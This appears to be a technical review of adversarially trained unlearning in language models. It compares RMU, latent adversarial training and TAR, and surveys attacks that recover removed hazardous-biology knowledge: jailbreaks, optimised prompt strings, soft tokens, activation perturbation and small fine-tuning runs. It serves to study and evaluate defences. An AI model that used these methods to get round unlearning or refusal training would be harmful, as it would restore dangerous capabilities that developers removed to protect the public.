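# Adversarially Trained Unlearning: Does It Remove Knowledge or Hide It Better?

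## Unlearning, attacks on it, and training against those attacks

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. In a large language model, the target information (the facts or skills the developer wants gone) can be one person's private details, the text of a novel or a whole field such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Most methods are a form of fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model. Some add an attacker to that round, which tries to recover the target information while the model is updated to prevent this. Researchers disagree about whether adding the attacker removes the information from the model's weights or only trains the model to block the attacks used in training.

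The doubt comes from experiments on unlearning without any such attacker. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied Zephyr-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, before and after unlearning of hazardous biology. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 64.4% and the unlearned one 29.9%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on ten samples from a collection of general biology papers that excluded the hazardous topics, and its score rose to 61.6%. That is about 400 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions. Ten samples of unrelated biology can hardly have taught the model that many answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

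An obvious response, which we call hardening here, is to include fine-tuning of this kind, or some other attack, in the unlearning procedure and train until the attack stops working. A hardened model that withstands the attack has passed a stricter test than Zephyr-7B did, but the same doubt remains because an attack that nobody trained against may still work.

### Why developers unlearn after training

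Leaving unwanted material out of the training data would be cleaner than unlearning it later. But language models learn from trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and finding every harmful passage in a corpus of that size is nearly impossible, as Łucki and colleagues point out. Often, the reason to remove material also emerges only after training. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists legal reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand erasure of their personal data, and publishers such as the *New York Times* have sued over the use of their articles. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but this is generally infeasible for modern language models, as Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) note in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, so unlearning methods try to approximate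 the result with less computation.

Much of the interest in hardening depends on a further argument about hazardous knowledge. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is safer because an unlearned model still lacks the knowledge to help even if someone jailbreaks it. This argument is sound only if the knowledge is really gone, since a model that still has it can be jailbroken in the same way as one trained to refuse.

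Unlearning methods typically use two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set represents everything on which performance should stay the same. For a privacy request, the forget set can be exactly the data that someone wants deleted. For a hazardous field, it is only a sample, and the developer hopes the effect will extend to related facts that the sample doesn't include. Ataee and Triantafillou call the first task "untraining", which means removing the influence of particular data, and the second "unlearning", which means removing a broader concept or behaviour.

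The choice of retain set determines which other knowledge unlearning damages. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets differed clearly in content. Their unlearned Zephyr-7B kept most of its college biology (68.1% before, 63.2% after), but its score on ordinary virology questions, which it was supposed to retain, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Nothing in the retain set distinguished dangerous virology from textbook virology.

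### Gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breaking

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Normal training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the next word of each text; gradient ascent adjusts them so that the probability falls on the forget set. What the training pushes down is the logarithm of that probability, which has no floor, so the procedure can wreck the whole model if it goes on too long. Gradient difference, the usual remedy, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

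$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to text $y$ after text $x$, $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ is the weight on retention.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method Li and colleagues introduced, and the one behind the unlearned Zephyr-7B above. It works on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. At the start it draws one random direction $u$ and keeps it fixed. Training then pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a long vector in that direction whenever the text comes from the forget set, and holds them near their original values when it comes from the retain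 set:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at that layer, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on retention. The method averages the squared distances over the words of the text. Later layers cannot use the misdirected activations, so the model tends to produce gibberish on the forgotten subject. The method updates only three layers.

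Circuit breaking (Zou and colleagues, 2024), also called representation rerouting, is a similar method. It also retrains the model to disrupt its activations on unwanted text, but it trains them to be orthogonal to the original model's activations on the same text instead of moving them toward a fixed target. The method began as a defence against harmful outputs in general, and its classification is still unsettled. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the unlearning methods in one half of the study and among the refusal-trained models in the other.

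Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent counts as removal-intended because it is meant to reverse the learning itself, while steering activations to a random vector counts as suppression-intended. These labels describe only the aim, and their survey reviews evidence that many removal-intended methods behave like suppression in practice.

### Attacks, sorted by access

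An elicitation attack is any attempt to recover the target information from an unlearned model. The possible attacks depend on which part of the system the attacker can access.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Typical forms |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Sending prompts; some automated searches also need the model's gradients | Jailbreaks written by people, machine-optimised strings |
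| The activations | Running the model oneself and stepping in between its layers | Perturbing word embeddings or hidden states, deleting a direction from them |
| The weights | A copy of the weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning, pruning |

Che and colleagues call the attacks in the last two rows tampering attacks, and argue for using them even on models whose weights are not public. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so failing to find one that works is weak evidence that none exists. An evaluator can instead give the attacker more power than a real user would have and treat whatever the attack elicits as a warning, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. The case is stronger still for testing erasure, because erasure concerns what is in the weights, regardless of who holds them.

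Fine-tuning results need more careful interpretation than those of other attacks. Fine-tuning a model to bring back forgotten knowledge is called a relearning attack. If the attacker trains on the forget set itself, a recovered score may reflect new learning. Łucki and colleagues therefore worked mainly with small or unrelated datasets. Their criterion for failed unlearning requires substantial recovery, either without changing the weights or with data that shares little or no information with the target knowledge. New learning is much less of a concern with attacks on inputs and activations, because they leave the weights unchanged and can mostly expose only knowledge the model already has.

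### WMDP-Bio as a yardstick

Most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge report only accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues built this test as part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, and academics and technical consultants wrote its 1,273 four-option questions. The evaluator takes the option letter that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score merely by declining to answer in words.

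The test is a proxy because publishing questions about truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge. Its questions instead cover material that is closely related to the dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. They warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because knowing separate facts is far from being able to use them. To check the proxy, they also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public test, both before and after RMU.

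Comparisons with the 25% chance level also need caution. On 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about 2.5 points of 25% in 95% of cases. The unlearned Zephyr-7B's 29.9% is therefore above guessing, but the score alone doesn't show whether the surplus comes from leftover hazardous knowledge, general biology or clues in the wording of the options. A score of exactly 25% would show only that the model did no better than guessing when asked in that way.

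### Hardening as a contest

Methods that harden a model differ a great deal in detail, but one general objective covers them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\;\max_{a\in A}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big(a(\theta);\,D_f\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\,D_r\big)\Big]$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer adjusts, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets. An attack is written $a$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model under that attack, whether the attack adds a string to the prompt, shifts the activations or fine-tunes the weights. The training attack class $A$ is the fixed family of attacks that the attacker may choose from. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is high when the attacked model still reveals the target information and low when it does not. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the unattacked model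 has become worse on the retain set, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss.

The formula describes training that alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the attacker finds the attack in $A$ that recovers the most forgotten knowledge from the current weights. In the outer step, the developer changes the weights so that even this attack recovers less, without damaging the model's other abilities. If $A$ contains only the attack that does nothing, the formula reduces to ordinary unlearning, and with log-probability as the forget loss it becomes gradient difference.

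Methods differ mainly in their choice of $A$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) lets the attacker perturb internal activations, while Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) lets it run simulated fine-tuning. The attacker used in training is weaker than the one in the formula. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large model, so the attacker gets a limited number of steps, and the hardened model may have learned to resist only the attacks found in that short search.

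### Removal or concealment

The forget term depends on the weights only through the attacked models $a(\theta)$, with $a$ taken from $A$. Two settings of the weights that behave alike under every attack in $A$ therefore get the same forget loss, even if the target information is absent from one and intact in the other, so a low training loss does not show whether the information is gone. Only attacks from outside $A$ can reveal the difference, which is why the literature relies so heavily on held-out attacks, those of a kind the hardening did not use.

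Under the removal hypothesis, the weights no longer contain the target information after hardening. Held-out attacks should then fail along with the ones in $A$, regardless of how much access they have to the model. Fine-tuning on the forgotten text could still reteach the material, but it should take roughly as much data and training as it would for a model that had never seen it.

The concealment hypothesis is that the weights still carry the information and hardening has only made it harder to reach. "Concealment" here doesn't imply any intention in the model. If the hypothesis is right, some attack outside $A$ should recover the information using only a few examples that don't contain the answers. It is also possible that some facts are erased while others are only harder to reach.

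Recovering the information once with little effort is enough to show that it was still there, but a failed attack leaves open whether the information was removed or only hidden from that attack. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) make the practical point that an unlearning method is only as secure as the class of adversary it has been tested against.

The first claims that RMU was robust rested on little adversarial testing. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues described the method as robust, and the Center for AI Safety said on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that even jailbreaking failed to draw hazardous information from a model after unlearning with CUT, the predecessor of RMU. The paper's evidence from adversarial attacks came from one automated prompt attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a string of text that makes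 a model start answering. Li and colleagues ran it on two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, against the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B. The original model began answering in under 50 search steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

Li and colleagues' second line of evidence came from linear probes, small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations, which did only slightly better than chance. But they concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, and they report in an appendix that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score on the cybersecurity test. They left fine-tuning outside their threat model, arguing that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning, just before it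 serves the model.

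## What removal means, and what an attack can show

If fine-tuning restores a model's score on a test of knowledge it was meant to forget, whether the unlearning has failed depends on its purpose. A company that keeps its weights private may not mind if only fine-tuning can recover the knowledge, but a regulator who has ordered the deletion of someone's data would mind a great deal. Researchers use three standards: how much information about the answer remains in the weights, how closely the model resembles one retrained without the data, and how much effort an attacker needs to recover the knowledge. Knowledge can be very hard to recover even when all of the information is still in the weights.

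### The information standard

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training text said so. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not be predictably different in that world, though the ordinary randomness of training can still make them vary. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Removal is then complete if and only if

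$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If it is zero, nobody could use the unlearned weights to do better than guessing, even with unlimited time and computing power.

The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that has unlearned the WHO's founding date can still rule out implausible dates from its general knowledge of history. The definition also does not require the model to keep its other abilities. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy it, so a developer still needs to test performance on the retain set separately.

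### The retraining standard

An older definition compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for this. Training is random, so they compare probability distributions over models:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

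$\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the model retrained on the remaining data, $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a model's distribution, and $\tau$ is the difference the evaluator will tolerate. Exact unlearning means the two models' distributions are identical.

Exact unlearning also meets the information standard, provided the remaining data does not reveal the answer. If other documents state the same fact, the retrained model will learn it too, and an unlearned model that retains it still passes the exact unlearning test. That is reasonable when one person has asked to have particular records deleted, but much less useful for hazardous biology, where deleting one textbook leaves all the others. Yoon and colleagues therefore say that WMDP measures capability suppression rather than unlearning as they define it. The benchmark closest to their definition is TOFU, which uses invented authors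 and compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

Whether knowledge counts as removed depends largely on whether we compare models' weights or their outputs. Ren and colleagues define the goal through outputs, but two models can give the same outputs and contain different information. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model with unwanted abilities and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never acquired them. The outputs came to match almost perfectly, yet the first model still relearned those abilities much faster than the second learned them.

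The tolerance $\tau$ also needs a justification. One way to set it is to measure how much retrained models differ from one another. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) does this for the internal activations of small image classifiers. Most unlearning methods produced models that fell outside this normal variation, even when accuracy on the forgotten images was close to zero. Another retrained model, included as a check, did not.

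### The cost standard

A developer may require only that recovery take more resources than an attacker has. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formalizes this standard for harmful fine-tuning in general. The defender sets a limit on how harmful the model may become. Under "strong resistance", the model stays within the limit however long the attacker trains. Under "weak resistance", it may eventually cross the limit, but only after more training than the attacker has the resources to do. Current defences often provide only weak resistance. BECON, the method tested in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

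Evaluations of unlearning also often fix how much data and training the attacker gets. Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning attack uses 50 documents from the forget set and at most 500 training steps. They limited the attack to compare how easily knowledge returns after different unlearning methods, and they note that a stronger one would recover more from every model.

Training can make knowledge hard to recover without removing it. Suppose fine-tuning brings back the WHO's founding date after 10,000 steps. Against an attacker who can run only 1,000 steps, the model meets a standard that only requires recovery to be difficult, but its weights still contain the date. Encryption is an extreme case. Someone with unlimited time could decrypt a file by trying every key, so the information is all there, but in practice nobody can read it without the key.

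An attack can also succeed after the knowledge has been removed, since an attacker who has the forgotten text may be able to reteach it with little training. This is why Deeb and Roger are wary of using relearning time to test removal. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell from the number of training steps whether the model recovered hidden knowledge or learned it anew.

### How many bits a successful attack reveals

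A successful attack gives a lower bound on the information that remains, so the information standard can be applied even though nobody can rerun history with a different founding date. For example, if nobody could guess a yes-or-no fact better than chance, but an attacker with the unlearned weights answers correctly 90% of the time, the weights still contain information about that fact.

Two results from information theory, both covered by Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, turn this success rate into bits. The first is the data processing inequality: no amount of processing can add information about the answer, so the weights contain at least as much as the attacker's guess $\hat{Y}$. The second is Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess with a given error rate $p$.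 With two possible answers, the limit is the binary entropy $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which has the same value for 0.1 and 0.9. Putting the two together gives

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)\;\ge\;I\big(\hat{Y};Y\big)\;\ge\;1-h(0.9)\;\approx\;1-0.47\;=\;0.53\ \text{bits}$$

So at least about 0.53 of the original one bit is still in the weights. This minimum falls quickly as the attack's success rate drops, to 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.03 bits at 60%.

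The calculation rests on a few assumptions:

- Both answers were equally likely beforehand, given ordinary background knowledge.
- The answer reaches the attacker only through the weights. Nothing in the attack's training data, its prompts or any other model it uses gives the answer away.
- The true success rate is 90%. Estimating it takes many facts, and the 0.53 bits is then a minimum for the average fact, so some individual facts may be gone entirely.

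Deeb and Roger use test sets of 157 questions. With one set of that size, sampling error makes a measured rate of 90% compatible with a true rate of about 85%, which would lower the minimum to 0.4 bits.

The number of bits also depends on what $Y$ is. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) estimates how much information about $Y$ survives in a model's activations, and this estimate is also a minimum. But in that paper, $Y$ is whether a text belonged to the forget set. A model could recognise a forgotten text without being able to supply any of the facts in it, so these bits are weaker evidence that the facts remain.

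### Why failed attacks prove less

If an attacker does no better than a coin toss, the attack sets a lower bound of zero bits on the information left in the weights, so the whole answer could still be there. To establish absence, an evaluator would have to show that no possible attack beats guessing, or at least that the attacks tested cover every route by which the information could come out. Nobody has such a set of attacks for large language models, and Ren and colleagues found no theory that guarantees removal.

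Deeb and Roger build this requirement into their framework, where the best unlearning method is the one that lets the strongest attack recover the least knowledge. In practice they have to pick an attack, and theirs retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts to test whether it also recovers others. They acknowledge that this attack could fail if unlearning had hidden each fact in a separate part of the network.

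A failed attack is evidence of removal only if the same attack works on some model known to have hidden knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three of the five optimisers tested (the algorithms that adjust the weights during fine-tuning) produced no usable attack. One of them recovered nothing from any model, and another ruined the general performance of every model. An evaluator who had tried only those three would have judged every unlearning method equally robust.

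### Recoveries that are not valid

A successful attack can also mislead if it breaks one of the assumptions behind the 0.53-bit figure. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens often enough to undermine much of the evidence against unlearning. Its experiments examine attacks that teach the model the answer, prompts that supply it, and test formats that change the result.

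**Teaching the fact.** Evaluators often fine-tune on retain data, assuming that it cannot teach the forgotten facts. Feng and colleagues tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known the answers. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the rest, although different questions concerned different people. Either the questions share patterns that help with the answers, or the model became better at multiple-choice tests. In an unlearned model, either effect would look like recovered knowledge.

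The format of the fine-tuning data also mattered. Feng and colleagues compared two unlearned models, one made with RMU on running text and the other with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, on multiple-choice questions. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attacker who uses a different format may therefore recover little and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

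An optimised prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it can carry information that forces the right answers. Łucki and colleagues raised an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score to nearly 55% with a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to pick the right option on 55% of about 1,300 questions.

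This shows only that the answers would fit in the string. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so information about the other answers would have had to come from somewhere else. It could have come from the original model, because the optimisation also pulls the unlearned model's activations towards the original's.

Feng and colleagues then tried to inject answers deliberately. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then optimised a string against that copy using seven of the questions. Adding the string to the prompts of the ordinary Llama model, without this training, raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over some answers from the overfitted copy, which had seen all of them. It may also have helped the ordinary model use biology it already knew. To separate these two effects, researchers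 would need to compare the string with one optimised on a model that had never seen the test.

The evidence is much clearer for soft tokens, which are vectors that an attacker with full access to the model feeds in directly in place of words. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised soft tokens separately for each question until the model produced the desired answer about a TOFU author. With Llama 2, this took an average of 3.1 soft tokens on the original model, which had not been trained on the material, and 3.0 on a version that had. After unlearning by seven methods, it took between 3.1 and 3.4. The attack worked about equally well whether or not there was anything to recover. Chen and colleagues could even make a model output random strings of more than 400 characters with ten soft tokens. The attacker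 has to know the answer to optimise for it, so a successful attack doesn't show that the model still contained it.

**Guessing and test format.** Multiple-choice scores overstate what a model knows when the options give the answer away, and they also depend on the scoring method. When Feng and colleagues tested an unlearned model with an optimised string in the prompt, it scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio if they took its most probable option letter as the answer, but 26.3% if it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, especially on models unlearned with NPO. Accuracy returned to its original level when measured by option letters, but not when measured by the probability of the answer's text.

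Feng and colleagues conclude that such attacks may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is still there. That conclusion is too strong if the standard is whether the weights contain the information. If the attack adds no information and the options contain no clues, a model that consistently picks the right letter must have some information about the answer. Its failure to write the answer out is better evidence of how useful the remaining knowledge would be to an attacker than of whether any remains.

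Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing. "Minimal information injection" means adding as little information to the model as possible, and they recommend that evaluators disclose a budget for how much they add. "Downstream task awareness" means testing the model in the ways people will use it, including free writing, and reporting results for each format. They also suggest checking whether a very short added string can elicit an answer, since a string shorter than the answer has little room to contain it. On WMDP-Bio, the median answer was 2.5 times as long as the shortest string that elicited it from the original Zephyr-7B, and 1.25 times as long after RMU. Ordinary phrases are easy to elicit from any language model, so this test also needs a comparison with a model that never learned the material.

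### Whether safety requires removal

Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal. If every attack a malicious user could carry out fails, it may not matter that the knowledge is still in the weights. Ren and colleagues take a similar view of commercial products, where suppression may be enough as long as the model does not reproduce the material in expected use. They think data protection law may require more.

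It is hard to determine how much effort an attack requires. Deeb and Roger point out that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and that evaluators have overestimated it, so they prefer the stricter target. Any estimate is based on the easiest attack tried so far, and a better attack can only lower it. A developer who keeps the weights private can respond by updating the model, but once the weights are public, people can keep attacking the old copy indefinitely.

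## Training against perturbed activations, and testing with other attacks

A prompt that recovers forgotten knowledge works by changing the model's activations so that the later layers can produce the answer. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker changes the activations directly instead of through a prompt, and the developer updates the weights until the model does badly on the forget set despite the change.

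Attacking activations takes much less computation than attacking prompts, because activations are continuous and the attacker can follow a gradient. An attacker searching over words has to try one substitution after another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the computation needed to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. R2D2, a method that searches for adversarial strings throughout training, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as their version with LAT.

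They also hoped that LAT would remove unwanted abilities more thoroughly. Models seem to represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden layers than in the input text, so an attack there might act on the mechanism behind a behaviour, whatever wording triggers it. If that is right, a model trained with LAT should also withstand fine-tuning, even though LAT never trains against it.

### One round of LAT

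Sheshadri and colleagues use "targeted" LAT, in which the attacker tries to produce one particular unwanted output. In unlearning, that output is the forget-set text itself. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer. The lower part, $f_\theta$, turns text into activations, and the upper part, $g_\theta$, turns activations into probabilities for the next token.
2. Run a forget-set passage through $f_\theta$ and search for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $g_\theta$ predict the passage well when added to the activations. The length of $\delta$ must not exceed a limit $\epsilon$.
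3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model predicts the passage badly even with $\delta$ in place.
4. In the same update, train on retain-set text without any perturbation, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The attacker then starts again on new passages and the updated weights. Its search in step 2 takes a series of gradient steps and shortens $\delta$ back to the limit whenever a step goes past it, a procedure called projected gradient descent. In symbols, the attacker solves

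$$\delta^{*}(x)=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(x_j\mid x_{<j};\,\delta\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of the passage, $x_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta(\cdot\,;\delta)$ is the model's probability with $\delta$ added to the activations. For unlearning by gradient ascent, the developer then solves

$$\min_\theta\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\sum_j\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j};\,\delta^{*}(x))\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\sum_j\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j};\,0)$$

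The forget term uses $\log(1-p)$ instead of the $\log p$ used in ordinary gradient ascent, so the loss has a lower bound. Once the model gives the forgotten text almost no probability, the loss can barely decrease further, so training is less likely to keep damaging the model.

Without the limit $\epsilon$, an attacker could change the activations enough to make the upper layers output almost anything, including facts the model never learned, much as Chen and colleagues did with soft tokens. The developer would then be training against answers that the attacker had supplied. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the attacker recovers nothing and the procedure is close to ordinary unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values, and they report that the results also depended on the dataset and the layers attacked.

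### Where the attack enters RMU

RMU pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction $u$. With LAT, the developer does the same while the attacker pushes back:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x;\,\delta^{*})-c\,u\rVert^2\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

Only the forget term has changed. It now pushes $h_\theta(x;\delta^{*})$, the activation at RMU's chosen layer after the attacker has perturbed the model, toward $c\,u$. The retain term is computed without the perturbation.

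The attacker here still tries to make the model predict the forget-set text, not to maximise the distance that the developer is minimising. Their objectives are therefore less directly opposed than in the general formula for hardening, where the attacker maximises the developer's own forget loss.

RMU trains three neighbouring layers and measures the distance at the last of them. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results by attacking the layer just before that one. When they attacked one layer earlier still, they had to reduce $\epsilon$, because otherwise the attack prevented any unlearning.

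LAT does not change which layers RMU trains, so any facts stored in the other layers are still there after training, even if the model resists perturbations well.

### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues provided the first evidence that LAT helps against relearning. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B using gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without LAT, and ran every version with three random seeds. Their relearning attack trained the model for up to 20 steps on a single batch of two examples from the forget set. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept its highest score. LAT trains the model only against perturbed activations, so relearning was a held-out attack.

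The original model scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio. After relearning, the RMU models averaged 50.3% and the RMU-LAT models 43.0%. Over both subjects and both methods, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when LAT was not used, and 59.9% when it was. LAT reduced general ability only slightly. With RMU, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by 1.2 points.

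These averages are imprecise, though, because each comes from only three runs. The two WMDP-Bio figures for RMU have standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the 7.3-point difference between them has a standard error of about 9.4 and could easily be due to chance. The other three comparisons also favoured LAT, by 2.2 to 7.6 points, and each of these differences was between 1.5 and 2 times its standard error. Together, these results make a small benefit likely.

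The 59.9% matters more than the difference for judging whether the knowledge was removed. Two passages cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the hardened models must still have had much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. Sheshadri and colleagues say even the hardened models have much room for improvement here. They write that their results overall "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT can remove the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour, and they leave the study of mechanisms to later work.

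### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues tested LAT against much stronger attacks, and the LAT model did worse than plain RMU. Three of them had also worked on the earlier paper, so a misunderstanding of the method probably doesn't explain the result.

They unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods, using 1,600 forget-set passages for each. They saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) per method and added one publicly released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each model. The tampering attacks perturbed the word embeddings or a hidden layer, pruned 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. One kind of fine-tuning used general Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers: one updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA,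 which takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices.

Each prompt string or perturbation had to work on every test question. This requirement guards against attacks that force the right answer to one question at a time. Che and colleagues optimised these attacks on 64 questions that they kept out of the test.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best checkpoint of each method. The share regained is the accuracy gained in the attack divided by the accuracy lost in unlearning. MT-Bench uses written answers to test whether the model can still hold a conversation.

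| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
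| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |

Representation noising trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J removes activation directions that matter for the forget set.

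For RMU, the calculation is (57 − 26) / (70 − 26), or about 70%. For RMU+LAT, it is (64 − 32) / (70 − 32), or about 84%. TAR was the only method to withstand attack, but its model's text was often not fluent. Among the methods that kept the model usable, plain RMU was the most resistant.

Two results suggest that the attacks did not teach the models biology from scratch. First, the best tampering attack raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that the fine-tuning data held few new answers. This check is imperfect because a model that already knows most of the material has less to learn from such data. The second result is more convincing. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

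### Why the two comparisons point in opposite directions

LAT lowered the share of lost knowledge that was regained in one study and raised it in the other. The studies differ less when recovery is measured in points of accuracy. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the strongest attack restored 31 points to the RMU model and 32 to the RMU+LAT model. The shares differ because unlearning had removed only 38 points from the RMU+LAT model, compared with 44 from the RMU model.

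The cybersecurity results of Sheshadri and colleagues show the reverse. Relearning raised RMU's score from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU-LAT's from 24.4% to 31.0%, a gain of 6.6 points each. RMU-LAT regained a smaller share of what it had lost because it had lost more. In both cases, LAT affected how far the score fell during unlearning but barely affected how far fine-tuning raised it. This pattern is only suggestive, since models that score at chance can still differ in how deeply unlearning changed them.

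LAT looks more useful with gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent recovered completely on WMDP-Bio, going from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model. The version with LAT gained more points, going from 26.9% to 55.4%, but still ended about seven points below the original.

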